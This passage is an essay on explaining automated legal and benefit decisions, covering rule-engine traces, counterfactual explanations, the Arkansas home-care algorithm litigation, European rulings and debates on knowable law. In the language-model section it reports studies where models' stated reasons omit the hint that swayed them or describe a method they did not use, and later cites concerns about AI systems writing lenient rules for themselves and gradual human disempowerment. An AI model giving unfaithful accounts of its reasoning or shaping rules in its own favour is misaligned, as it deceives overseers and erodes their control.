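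Chesterman's complex category covers two situations that differ considerably in law. In the first, a claimant can't read program code and needs an expert, who might work out how it decided her case in an afternoon. In the second, the code contains thousands of interacting rules. The expert can still follow her case through it, but may understand no better than she does how the rules treat everyone else. Experts are therefore a good remedy for a person who wants an explanation, but much less help to a supervisor who wants to understand the system.

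Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas also distinguished inscrutable models from non-intuitive ones in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018). A model is inscrutable if nobody can practically work out its rules, and non-intuitive if people can read the rules but can't see why they make sense. Suppose a fraud model flags everyone who applies on a Tuesday. A claimant could read that rule and still not understand why the day matters. When a statute contains an odd rule, somebody can usually look up what the legislature was trying to do, but a pattern in the data may have no purpose behind it. For this reason, Selbst and Barocas wanted developers to document the choices they made in building a model.

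| Obstacle to understanding | What might help |
|---|---|
| The owner keeps the rules secret | A court order to disclose them |
| The reader lacks technical or legal training | An expert, or an account in plain language |
| The rule set is too large to follow | An account of only the rules that affected this case |
| A learned model has no readable steps | Tests of how its answers change, or a different system |
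| The rule is readable but makes no sense | The rule's purpose, and the name of whoever chose it |

Regulators approve some medicines without knowing how they work, as long as trials show that they are effective. Chesterman thinks opacity is a bigger problem in law. It can lead to worse decisions, because nobody catches the mistakes, and it can hide unlawful ones, such as decisions that depend on race. Some decisions also get their legitimacy from the reasoning behind them, so a correct result isn't enough without reasons.

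Chesterman's main example in *AI's "Black Box" Problem* is Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced to six years in prison, partly on the basis of a risk score from a program called COMPAS. Neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the program had calculated the score. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because other factors supported it, but required a written warning about the software's secrecy and limited accuracy in future cases. Such a warning is of little use to a defendant whose score is wrong, because he still can't check it.

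### From 200 steps to one reason

A rule engine's trace removes some of this opacity by recording every step. But a trace is different from an explanation, which its recipient can understand and use to accept or challenge the decision.

Suppose a state pays a rent supplement to households of three with a countable income of no more than $2,000 a month. A mother of two earns $600 a week and pays $120 a month for childcare. The rule engine refuses her claim and records 200 steps, including these eight:

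| Step | Record |
|---|---|
| 1 | Application received March 3 |
| 38 | Household size: 3 |
| 71 | Wage: $600 × 52 ÷ 12 = $2,600 a month |
| 72 | Less 20 percent: $2,080 |
| 118 | Childcare: $120 claimed, $50 allowed, $70 disallowed (no provider number) |
| 119 | $2,080 − $50 = $2,030 |
| 164 | $2,030 is above the limit of $2,000 |
| 200 | Supplement: $0 |

The other 192 steps cover details such as her address and the children's ages. If the agency mails her the whole printout, it will have disclosed everything, but she will very likely miss step 118. Three sentences would help her more. Her countable income was $30 above the limit. The agency ignored $70 of childcare because one receipt lacked the provider's registration number. If she sends the number, her countable income will be $1,960 and she will qualify.

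A contrastive explanation identifies the smallest change of fact that would have altered the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularized the idea in data protection law in 2018, under the name "counterfactual explanation". Such an explanation suits a large legal framework because it leaves out every rule that made no difference.

A rule engine can find such changes by trial and error, changing one or more facts, rerunning the case and checking whether the result differs. With 40 yes-or-no facts, it needs 40 runs to try every single change and another 780 to try every pair. At a thousandth of a second per run, that would take less than a second. The trace shortens the search, because changing a single fact that the engine never checked can't affect the result. For an amount such as the wage, the program can find the tipping point to the nearest cent in about 16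 runs by repeatedly halving the range. This method can fail if the result flips more than once, for example because a much lower wage would disqualify her under a different rule.

The hard part is deciding which changes count as small. The mother would also have qualified if she had earned $9 a week less, or if she had a third child and the limit were higher for a household of four. Neither fact helps her. So someone has to specify which facts the program varies and how it ranks the changes. A sensible agency would put missing documents and disputed figures first.

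An explanation of an automated decision should include the facts that the person can't change. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man who asked why a lender had automatically rejected him. He learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. He couldn't change his sex or his mother tongue, but he needed to know that they had counted against him to make a discrimination complaint.

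Some engines don't keep the records that this requires. *XAI-LAW* (Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues, 2026) encodes parts of the Italian Criminal Code in a logic language whose solver returns results without showing which rules produced them, so it adds a tool that reconstructs the reasoning as a graph. The program also handles vague terms by working out the outcome for each possible reading. For example, how closely a stolen object adhered to the victim's body can make the difference between snatch theft and robbery, but the law has no scale for this, so the program works out the outcome for each level of closeness. If a photograph shows a gap between the handbag and the victim's waist, a user can rule out the closest levels. A judge can then see which verdict follows from each finding about the handbag, and make that finding herself.

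Missing facts need different treatment. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that cites the legal sources for any conclusion it reaches. If the rules lead to no conclusion, it prompts the user for the missing fact most likely to settle the matter. If the rules contradict one another, it refers the conflict to an expert. A similar approach in Tennessee's TEDS could have helped the people whose category markers failed to load.

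But a contrastive explanation takes the encoded rules for granted. The agency could have accurately told a woman with a false Robodebt bill that she would owe nothing if her annual income had been lower. That explanation wouldn't have revealed that the government had no right to average her income. To challenge the rule, she would need to know which rule the agency had applied and which law was supposed to authorize it.

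### A language model's stated reasons

If an agency asks a language model to decide a claim and give reasons, the reasons will probably be good. But the model generates them as text, just as it generates the decision, and they may not be faithful, the term researchers use for stated reasons that describe what actually produced an answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent.

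Another Anthropic study from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the steps inside a model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the one. The answer was correct and the method it described was valid, but the model had used a different one. Both studies used older models, and the rates for current models could be quite different.

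In a benefits office, the hint might be a caseworker's note in the mother's file that reads "I have doubts about this one". The model refuses her claim and cites the income limit. She corrects the income figure, but the note is still in the file, so the model refuses the claim again and cites a different reason.

A model's reasons can arguably be enough to show that a single decision is lawful, because legal reasons exist to justify a decision, whatever caused it. An appeal court can check whether they support the result under the law, as it does with a human's reasons. But the mother also needs to know what she could change to get a different result, and she can learn that only from the real causes, which may differ from the reasons given. This problem doesn't arise in an ordinary rule engine, where the steps that justify the result also cause it.

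The agency can look for the causes from outside the model by deleting the note and running the case again. It would need to do this many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. It would also need the version that made the original decision, which may have changed or disappeared since, as Simpson and colleagues found. Without that version, the agency can't reliably explain the decision.

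A simpler design would limit the model to reading documents and leave the decision to a rule engine. The refusal letter could then list the facts the model extracted, such as "childcare: $50". The mother doesn't need to know how the model arrived at $50, because she knows what she paid. This doesn't work if the model also decides open-textured questions, such as whether the childcare was "necessary", because she can't check that answer against a receipt.

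### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for aides who help disabled people eat, wash and get out of bed. For about 17 years, state nurses assessed each person and used their judgement to set the weekly hours of help, up to 56. In January 2016 the state began setting the hours with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. It used the answers to a 286-question assessment to put each person into one of 23 tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. The nurses could not move anyone to a different tier.

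Seven people sued in state court. The Supreme Court of Arkansas, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), recorded the hours that each of them had before and after reassessment:

| Plaintiff | Condition | Weekly hours before | Weekly hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledgerwood | Cerebral palsy | 56 | 32 |
| Jones | Cerebral palsy, multiple sclerosis | 40 | 19 |
| Sanders | Heart failure, kidney disease | 48 | 21 |
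| Strope | Incomplete tetraplegia | 56 | about 32 |
| Winston | Severe spinal conditions | 44 | 22 |
| Wolf | Quadriplegia | 56 | 37 |
| Yarra | Amputated leg, nerve damage | 42 | 33 |

Together they lost about 146 of their 342 weekly hours, or 43 percent. Louella Jones testified that she had gone without food because she couldn't prepare meals, and had sat in soiled clothing until her skin became irritated. By the plaintiffs' own account, 47 percent of people in the program had lost hours under the algorithm by May 2016, while 43 percent had gained some.

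A month before the change, the state wrote to everyone in the program that their services would be renamed but otherwise stay the same. When people asked why their hours had fallen, nurses told them it was because of the computer.

A separate federal lawsuit revealed the errors. At a hearing, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, who represented 90-year-old Ethel Jacobs, had one of the algorithm's designers, Brant Fries, work out her tier from her assessment. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation, and the state restored her hours. The software vendor had installed a version that left out diabetes. Fries later reported that this had disadvantaged about 19 percent of people in the program, though he didn't regard it as an error, since New York used the same version. The vendor did admit to a separate mistake in the coding of cerebral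 palsy, which had given hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

This algorithm was small by the standards of tax or welfare law. It filled about 20 printed pages and used only about 60 of the assessment's answers, and an expert could work through a case by hand during a hearing. The case is therefore poor evidence about rules that nobody can understand as a whole. It is much better evidence that a system can be opaque to everyone who operates it even though someone else understands it well. According to De Liban, only nine of 196 people who appealed at one stage won, mostly on procedural grounds. Some of the other cases may well have contained errors that neither the appellants nor the hearing officers could see.

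A contrastive explanation would have helped some of these people. Some lost dozens of hours a month because they scored three instead of four on a single item, and they could have disputed the score if they had known which item it was. But the explanation wouldn't have exposed the missing diabetes rule, because it would have listed only the facts that affected the result, and diabetes had no effect. To find an omission, people need to ask their own question, such as "what if I didn't have diabetes?", and see that the result stays the same. An agency could offer this cheaply by letting claimants and their lawyers change the facts and run the rules themselves.

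Arkansas lost both cases over notice, and neither ruling depended on whether the algorithm allocated care well. In November 2016, the federal judge ruled that the state hadn't adequately told people how it was changing their hours, a ruling that affected more than 7,000 people (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*, 2016). In May 2018, the state court barred the use of RUGs until the state had properly adopted the rule (Arkansas Department of Human Services, *Court Ordered Information*). The court lifted its ban after the state correctly adopted a new rule (Supreme Court of Arkansas, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019).

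### What courts and regulators require

In the United States, the duty to explain a benefit cut comes mainly from the constitutional right to due process. A person can't use her right to a hearing if she doesn't know what the hearing is about. The federal judge in the Jacobs case ordered Arkansas to explain in plain terms why it was reducing a person's care, refer specifically to the method, and be as specific as reasonably practicable about her health conditions.

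In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), a case about the system that replaced RUGs, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit relied on that order and listed similar rulings from elsewhere. Alaska's supreme court had objected to a notice that didn't show "how and why" the agency reached its decision. A court in North Carolina had sided with people who didn't understand the scores they had received. The Eighth Circuit let the new claim go ahead. One plaintiff, Jacquelyn Dearmore, alleged that her notice hadn't told her what she could do to keep her 143 hours a month.

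European law has gone further on the form an explanation should take. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman in Austria, identified only as CK. A phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good.

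The Court of Justice held that EU data protection law gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had thought CK should get the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other scores for comparison. But the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if the process is complex. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result.

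This comes close to requiring a contrastive explanation and rejecting a bare trace. But the expert also had a point, because a short explanation can be false, as CK's seems to have been, and somebody needs the details to find out. The judgment partly provides for this. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that a company's secrets don't prevent it from disclosing information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on each side. An agency would therefore do well to send the claimant a three-sentence explanation and keep the 200-step trace for her lawyer and the court.

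Two national courts had earlier dealt with government decisions. In decision 2018-765 DC, France's Constitutional Council allowed agencies to base individual decisions on an algorithm alone, under conditions. The agency must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked in their case. It can't rely solely on an algorithm whose principles it has to keep secret, or on one that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

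Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled in 2019 on software that had assigned teachers to schools. Some teachers had ended up in distant provinces without being told why. The judges accepted automation in principle, but held that the technical formula must come with an explanation that translates it into the underlying legal rule, so that citizens and judges can understand it. Such an explanation should be fairly easy to write for an encoding in Catala, where the code for each article sits beneath its text, but much harder for a program whose developers never looked at the statute.

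These rulings concern explaining one decision to one person, and none requires anyone to understand a whole framework. A good rule engine can support such an explanation however many other rules it contains. A decision can therefore be explained even if nobody can survey all the rules it was drawn from, and critics of automation who think otherwise are too pessimistic. The French decision comes closest to the critics' position because its requirements cover the system as well as the case: the agency must have mastery of the algorithm and of changes to it.

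Decisions made by language models are harder to explain. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on the right to an explanation. PPC Land reports that the guidance ranks systems by how easily an organization can explain them. Small sets of rules are among the easiest. Large rule systems take extra work to make transparent, such as showing the weight of each factor or explaining why the system reached one decision rather than another. The authority thinks no technique yet provides a sufficient explanation for the most opaque models, and an organization has to determine before deploying such a model whether it can meet its duties at all.

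The draft also rejects a language model's own account of its reasons. If a model answers that the square root of nine is three because three times three is nine, it has justified the answer without describing how it produced it. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the draft makes it practically impossible for an opaque language model to make automated decisions lawfully. But the commentary adds that the laws generally don't require a perfect technical reconstruction, and that a business can still explain the data, policies, model version and checks behind a decision. That seems reasonable for a general description of a system, but it would do little for a father who wants to know why his own claim failed. The draft may change, since the authority was still consulting on it.

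These European duties apply to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so an agency might try to avoid them by having an official approve each result.

### Do officials explain any better?

Supporters of automation can fairly point out that people also explain their decisions badly. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favored the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and practically all of them denied that position had influenced them. Their explanations look a lot like those of the model that followed a hint without mentioning it. The law doesn't always require reasons either, since juries needn't give any, as Chesterman acknowledges.

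Arkansas's nurses had no formula to disclose because they set care hours at their own discretion. Someone who got 40 hours from one nurse could not tell whether another would have given her 50. State officials said the old method invited favoritism, though people in the program pointed out that the state had no evidence of it. The federal Medicaid agency later refused to let nurses set hours by discretion, calling that approach "subjective", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

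So it would be unfair to reject software because nobody can describe everything that caused its answer, since officials can't do that for their own decisions either. But this doesn't excuse an agency from giving a usable reason, which courts expect from officials as well. The Eighth Circuit's list includes an Illinois case in which a judge let a claim proceed over a notice that attributed a cut in nursing care only to "the individual assessment and the medical documents provided", wording an official could have used without any software.

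Under the old Arkansas system, people could tell the nurse that she had missed something, and she could change their hours. Under RUGs, the nurse could neither change the hours nor explain the result, and a better explanation alone wouldn't have let her correct it. One coding mistake also affected everyone with cerebral palsy whose result depended on it, whereas a nurse's mistake affected only the people she assessed.

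Rule engines should be held to a higher standard of explanation than people. An engine can find the exact fact that would have changed a result, which most officials couldn't do for a case with 200 steps, so an agency that has such an engine has little excuse for sending a vague letter. Language models have less of an advantage over people, because their stated reasons can be just as unreliable. But if an agency has kept the version of the model that made a decision, it can have that version assess the file again without a sentence that may have biased the result. A nurse reassessing the file would still remember the sentence.

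## Whether people can be bound by law that nobody understands

An agency could explain every decision well to the person it affects, even if nobody understood the whole body of rules behind those decisions. Some critics think this isn't enough, because such rules shouldn't bind people in the first place. Their argument has four steps:

1. Law should guide what people do, so people must be able to know it.
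2. Nobody can know law in this way if only a machine can survey it.
3. Correct advice from a machine doesn't make up for this.
4. Legislatures therefore shouldn't make such law, or at least agencies shouldn't let machines apply it on their own.

"Law that nobody understands" can mean law that nobody understands as a whole, or law that nobody can understand even in part. Probably nobody understands all of SNAP's rules together, but a claimant's lawyer can read the sentence on shelter costs. If a neural network had learned to set benefits from data, there might be no such sentence to read. The argument that people can't be bound by law nobody understands is clearly stronger against the network, but it would matter more in practice if it also applied to ordinary statutes, because governments already have those.

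### King Rex

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the best-known account of why law has to be knowable. His book *The Morality of Law* tells the story of Rex, an inept king who keeps trying and failing to make law. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists the eight ways a ruler can fail: having no rules and deciding each case as it comes, keeping the rules from the people they affect, abusing retroactive legislation, writing rules nobody can understand, writing rules that contradict one another, demanding the impossible, changing the rules too often for anyone to rely on them, and announcing one set of rules but applying another.

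Avoiding these failures is part of what Fuller called the "inner morality" of law. H. L. A. Hart disagreed that law has to meet such standards to count as law. Pomona College's *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2024) explains that, for Hart, a rule is law if it passes the legal system's own test, such as a vote in Congress and the president's signature. An incomprehensible statute could pass that test. But the argument from knowable law doesn't depend on Fuller being right about what counts as law. Someone who agrees with Hart that the statute is valid can still think it works badly and treats people badly.

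Fuller's demands for publicity and for clarity are separate, and governments find publicity much easier. The United States publishes all of its federal statutes and regulations, and an agency could also publish every line of its software, but the public wouldn't understand any better what the rules require. Fuller wanted clarity because he thought lawmakers owe people the dignity of choosing whether to obey, and people can't choose to obey a rule they can't understand.

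No real legal system fully meets these standards, so the critics need to say how far a system can fall short before its laws stop binding people. Judge Hand couldn't follow the income tax act in 1947, but few people would say that Americans were therefore free to ignore it.

### Could people do without knowable statutes?

Some legal scholars accept that modern legislation is too long and complicated for people to know, but don't think this destroys the rule of law. Vincent Chiao, who calls the condition "hyperlexis", argues that the rule of law can survive it as long as people can contest what officials do to them. Edward Rubin goes further and regards most statutes as instructions from the legislature to government agencies. On his view, a family applying for food aid doesn't need to understand the regulation on shelter costs. If the legislature wants people to know how a statute affects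 them, it can tell the agency to explain it.

Lisa Burton Crawford, an Australian legal scholar, defends the older view that people should be able to know legislation. By her standard, an average person should be able to find a statute, navigate it and get a reasonable idea of its effect without spending an unreasonable amount of time or money. She doesn't expect anyone to know every statute or predict every ruling.

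Crawford argues, against Chiao, that complexity makes the law harder to contest as well as harder to plan around. People have to recognize that they have a case, then pay someone to work it out. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions makes about 12 million social security decisions a year. Courts in England and Wales received 2,490 applications for judicial review, on all subjects, in the year to March 2023. Even if every application had been about social security, that would be about one for every 4,800 decisions. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because people usually take benefit disputes to tribunals, which are cheaper than judicial review. It is harder to answer Crawford's further point that people who never apply for a benefit because they don't know it exists have no decision to contest.

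She replies to Rubin that people need to know many statutes that don't order them to do anything. Nobody punishes a man who makes his will incorrectly, but his house may go to someone he wouldn't have chosen. Visas, bankruptcy and welfare benefits are similar because people get them only if they meet the conditions and follow the right steps. People don't need to know how officials process their applications, but they do need to know what is available and how to apply.

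Crawford takes Rubin's suggestion about official explanations more seriously, and calls it the best defense of complex legislation. Automation would also help this suggestion more than the others, because software can answer everybody's questions at any hour.

### Correct advice without reasons

Suppose a self-employed woman has an app that always gives correct legal advice but never gives reasons. It warns her that she will lose her childcare subsidy if she bills a client before April 5, so she waits a week. It also prompts her to claim a tax credit she had never heard of. She never breaks the law by accident or misses a benefit.

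This woman can plan her life better than almost anyone can now. Crawford accepts that people can obey a law they know only through an adviser, so by that standard she can obey the law even if she knows it only through the app. If the point of knowing the law is to be guided by it, then machine advice makes up for the fact that nobody can understand the law as a whole, and the third step of the argument fails.

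The critics need a different reason for wanting people to know the law, and Weber offers a good one. People who know only the software's answer can't object to a bad rule. The April 5 rule might be an accidental result of two provisions that nobody had considered together, but the woman knows only the date, so she couldn't explain the problem to her representative. Günther (2026) argues in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* that citizens of a democracy should help write the law as well as be subject to it, which means they must be able to demand reasons for it and dispute them. He also fears that people who only follow directives, such as the microdirectives that Casey and Niblett imagine, will lose the capacity for moral judgement. That is speculation, and Günther treats the matter as one of degree. He sees little to object to in a chip that keeps a car within the speed limit.

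However, people who pay a tax lawyer often don't understand the advice either. They sign returns they couldn't have prepared, and hardly anyone thinks this makes tax law illegitimate. If tax law can bind these clients, it isn't obvious why the law can't bind the woman with the app.

Part of the answer is that the client could find out more if she wanted to. Her lawyer can give reasons, and another lawyer can check them against the same public text. Her lawyer also owes her loyalty, and she can sue if the work is careless. A better app could match most of this. It could give reasons, and its company could accept liability. A rival company's app could check the answers, although models from different companies sometimes make the same mistake, as they did on New York's tax credit.

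The more important difference is that other people understand the law that the client doesn't. Lawyers, academics, journalists and legislative staff each know some part of tax law well enough to criticize it in public, and she benefits from their criticism without following the details. If machines alone could survey the law, everyone would be as ignorant as the woman with the app. If the department's software alone had been able to follow Britain's State Pension rules, the former minister and the journalist who helped to expose the underpayments would have had very little basis for questioning the payments.

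So machine advice can replace a person's own knowledge of the law fairly well, but it can't replace members of the public who between them understand every part. This narrows the argument to one against law whose parts nobody can follow, with much less force against law that is merely too large for one person to understand.

#### When the agency gives the advice

Most people will get their explanation of the law from the agency that decides their case, not from an independent app that is always right. In *Simplexity* (2017), the American tax law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky found that the US tax agency's plain-language publications present complicated law as though it were simple. Some state a contested point as settled, some add the agency's own interpretation, and some leave out exceptions. In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), they raised similar concerns about the online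 tools that agencies use to answer questions.

This can do harm. Suppose a SNAP chatbot replaced the word "necessary" in the childcare rule with "from a registered provider". The new wording would be clearer and would give most users the right answer. But a mother who pays her sister to mind the children would never claim a deduction that the regulation might allow, while a mother in the same position who had a lawyer would claim it.

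Mistakes in a claimant's favor can hurt her too. Crawford points out that courts in many common law countries give an agency's reading of a statute little or no weight, so a person who relied on wrong official advice may have no remedy. If courts treated the advice as binding, an agency could in effect change the law by rewording its chatbot's answers. A legislature could reduce the problem by letting people who followed official advice keep the money, without making the advice binding in anyone else's case. But most people would still learn the rules that limit the agency's power mainly from the agency itself.

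### A traffic authority run by a machine

People wrote the law in all of these examples, but Solum (2019), in *Artificially Intelligent Law*, considers a machine that writes it too. He imagines an intersection in a future Shanghai where ten major roads, three highways, six light rail lines and 23 walkways meet. Traffic engineers can't control it, and some drivers sit in jams for days. The city therefore hands over its traffic to an AI system that makes, announces and enforces the rules.

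The system tries random variations of the rules and keeps those that work. The fine for running a stop sign is ¥2,000 if the sign is ordinary, ¥5,000 if it is flashing, and ¥10,000 if it is flashing, spinning and changing color. When the system detects a new kind of harmful driving, it can invent a word for it, add an offense to the traffic code and explain the word on billboards. Cranes remove offenders' cars. Within two years, traffic flows smoothly.

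Solum compares this system with the human agency it would replace. Legislatures already let unelected regulators write rules, and if that is democratic enough, letting a machine write them could be too. People might not be able to follow how the system chose a fine, but they can't see the backroom deals behind many statutes either. He concludes that the objection to the machine's legitimacy seems misplaced if it does as well as a human agency on democratic control, transparency and keeping to the legislature's principle.

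But he does insist that the rules themselves be public, because rules that existed only inside a neural network would amount to secret laws. He is more tentative about clarity, and says only that designers might also make sure people can understand the rules.

The demand for publicity leaves a gap, because the authority could meet it by publishing ten million rules, one for each state of the intersection. This doesn't happen in the story because the system works only if drivers learn what the signs mean, and they can learn only so many. A benefits agency has no such limit, because its software can pay a claimant the right amount under a formula she will never understand. Solum's example therefore makes machine-made law look more knowable than it would probably be in tax or welfare.

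The comparison with human agencies is still a fair test, and it rules out objections that apply equally to existing governments, but the result depends on what one compares. The machine would easily do better on traffic flow. A human agency would do better when a legislative committee asked why the fine had doubled, because a person who took part in the decision could answer, even if the answer was sometimes self-serving. Comparing one agency at a time could also justify replacing every agency without anyone considering the effect of replacing them all.

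#### Who decides what a rule means

Mireille Hildebrandt, who leads the COHUBICOL project, argues in *Introductory Address* (2023) that there has to be a gap between a rule and its execution, in which an independent court decides what the rule means. She thinks this gap protects people from arbitrary power, because without it the legislature or the agency would judge its own case. Some supporters of coded law consider the gap a defect. Hildebrandt doesn't discuss Solum's example, but her argument exposes a weakness in it, because the system in Solum's Shanghai both writes the rules and decides who broke them, and it can send people to jail.

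Solum could add an appeal to a human judge without spoiling the thought experiment. But the judge would have to understand a rule to interpret it, so at least the rules that somebody might dispute would have to be clear after all.

Hildebrandt also makes the stronger claim that law is fundamentally incomputable, because applying any rule takes judgement. This is hard to accept for a 20 percent earnings deduction, which software calculates every day. She agrees that people can make legal matters computable, but says there are different ways to do it and the choice between them matters. The choice between 730 and 731 days in section 121 is a small example.

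#### Would it still be law?

Solum asks whether a machine could do the job as well as people, but even if it did, its output might not be law, a question Avery (2026) takes up in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*. Avery calls problems such as bias and opacity "easy" because people can at least imagine solutions. The "hard" problem is whether a machine's ruling could have the same authority as an identical one from a judge. Some philosophers think it couldn't, either because legal authority comes from people deliberating together or because only a conscious being can take responsibility for a judgement.

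Avery also reports an experiment in which participants read a court ruling about the use of a public park. The ruling was the same in every version, but in one the judges worked alone, in another they used AI for research, and in a third the AI did the research and drafting and the judges approved the result. Participants gave the AI-drafted ruling significantly less moral authority and thought it less able to shape people's moral beliefs. Using AI only for research had a smaller effect in the same direction, and similar experiments on statutes had similar results.

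Avery acknowledges that there are only a few such studies and that they rely on surveys with modest samples. The studies also measure what people think of machine-made law, which doesn't settle whether people are right. Participants might have less respect for a ruling if they heard that the judge was 29, but the ruling would be just as binding. And everyone could read the ruling about the park, so the experiments provide little evidence about law that nobody understands. The results still matter in practice, because tax agencies depend on most people paying without resistance, and a loss of respect for the law would cost them a lot of money whether or not it was justified.

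### Would machines make the law more complicated?

If machines can draft and apply intricate law, legislators have one less reason to keep it simple. Suppose an exception to a benefit rule would be worth $100,000 to the people it helps. Training 5,000 caseworkers to apply it by hand, at $40 each for an hour, would cost $200,000, so the legislature leaves it out. If a programmer can add the exception for $2,000, it becomes worthwhile, and so do many other small exceptions that weren't worth the training.

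Each of these exceptions may be reasonable by itself, but together they make the law much harder to understand as a whole, and the budget doesn't account for the harm to the public when people can't keep track of the rules. Eventually the caseworkers can't apply the law without the software. By then they have stopped trying to understand the whole law, so a new exception doesn't give them more to learn, and this makes further exceptions easier to add.

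#### The evidence so far

Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier argue in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Schneier on Security, January 2025) that American legislators already have strong reasons to want complicated laws. They cite a study of federal laws from 1993 to 2014 that found significant laws passed under divided government were 65 percent more complex than similar laws passed when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. A Congress that distrusts the president tries to settle the details itself. Congress has had another reason to be specific since 2024, when the Supreme Court overturned the doctrine that had given agencies broad power to interpret unclear statutes. Legislators often lack the staff to write such detailed laws, so they get help from lobbyists. Sanders and Schneier expect AI to provide that help cheaply.

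The 65 percent figure is good evidence that politics creates a demand for complex law. But the study measured how precisely Congress divided power among agencies and officials, not how hard the laws were to follow, and it ended years before anyone drafted bills with language models. So it can't show that AI makes law more complex.

AI has begun to draft law. In 2023 a Brazilian city passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written, and the legislators who voted for it didn't know. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates has indicated that it will use AI to draft national legislation, and that the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to use it to draft regulations. None of these examples shows that the resulting law is harder to understand. Any effect will also be difficult to measure, because US federal law was already growing fast before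 language models could have contributed much.

#### AI could also make law clearer

Sanders and Schneier also describe how AI could improve legislation. If an insurance bill repeats a list of disasters and once leaves out floods, software would probably catch an omission that a person might miss. In 2015, a similarly small mistake, four words in the Affordable Care Act, put health coverage for more than 7 million Americans at risk. Ohio has used an AI tool to revise its administrative law since 2020. Kolt also acknowledges that AI might produce more consistent law, which would help with one of Rex's failures.

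A tool that removes contradictions could make the law more consistent but harder to understand, because it would let a legislature keep many more exceptions without their conflicting. The outcome depends on what legislators ask for. People who would gain from a new exception usually know it and lobby for it, while each person would gain only a little from a shorter code. More complexity therefore seems the more likely result, but this is a judgement about incentives, and nobody has yet observed it happening.

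#### Losing influence over the law

Kolt mainly asks what would become of the rule of law if, further in the future, AI systems much more capable than people wrote and enforced the law. They might change rules faster than people could learn them, write opinions that nobody could understand, or demand precautions that no human could take. Rules that adapted in real time would lack the publicity and generality that Fuller required, and Kolt thinks they would amount to arbitrary power rather than law. AI systems that helped write the rules on AI could also make those rules more lenient toward themselves. Kolt calls the general danger "legal disempowerment".

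*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the law without any machine seizing power. It argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and enforce the rules. States funded by oil revenue need their taxpayers less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the revenue, other governments could end up in a similar position. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what the law was and what to change, and citizens couldn't navigate the rules without AI help.

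This is a forecast, and the comparison with oil states supports its claim about taxes better than its claim about law. But one part of it has happened on a small scale, when Arkansas replaced nurses' discretion over care hours with an algorithm. Such discretion can produce favoritism, but it also gives ordinary people some influence over how the state treats them.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a warning sign, and requiring AI systems or their outputs to be understandable enough for people to navigate the law on their own. They admit that limiting AI often means giving up something valuable, which gives people a reason to evade the limits. For example, a legislature that refused to pass any benefit rule its own staff couldn't explain would sometimes have to choose a cruder rule over a fairer one.

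That sacrifice is easier to justify for new law than for law already in force. A legislature can decline to add an exception that nobody will be able to follow. But if an agency refuses to let software apply complicated rules that already exist, the rules stay just as complicated, and officials go on making the kind of mistakes that left British pensioners underpaid. The argument from knowable law is therefore a fairly good reason to limit how complicated legislatures make the law, but a weaker reason to bar software from applying complicated law that already exists. It can still support requiring a person to work alongside the software, but only if that person can notice when it is wrong.

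## What a human reviewer of single decisions can catch

Legislators who let software decide cases usually promise that a person will review the results. The reviewer looks at one decision at a time, so she doesn't have to understand the whole legal framework. But she does have to be able to tell a wrong decision from a right one, and legislators have written many laws on the assumption that she can.

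### Understanding, evidence and authority

Case review is meaningful when the reviewer understands the output, has the relevant facts and rules, and has authority to change the result. Public arguments tend to be about authority, which a legislature can easily grant. Understanding is harder to provide, and complex law can prevent it even when the reviewer has the facts, the rules and the authority.

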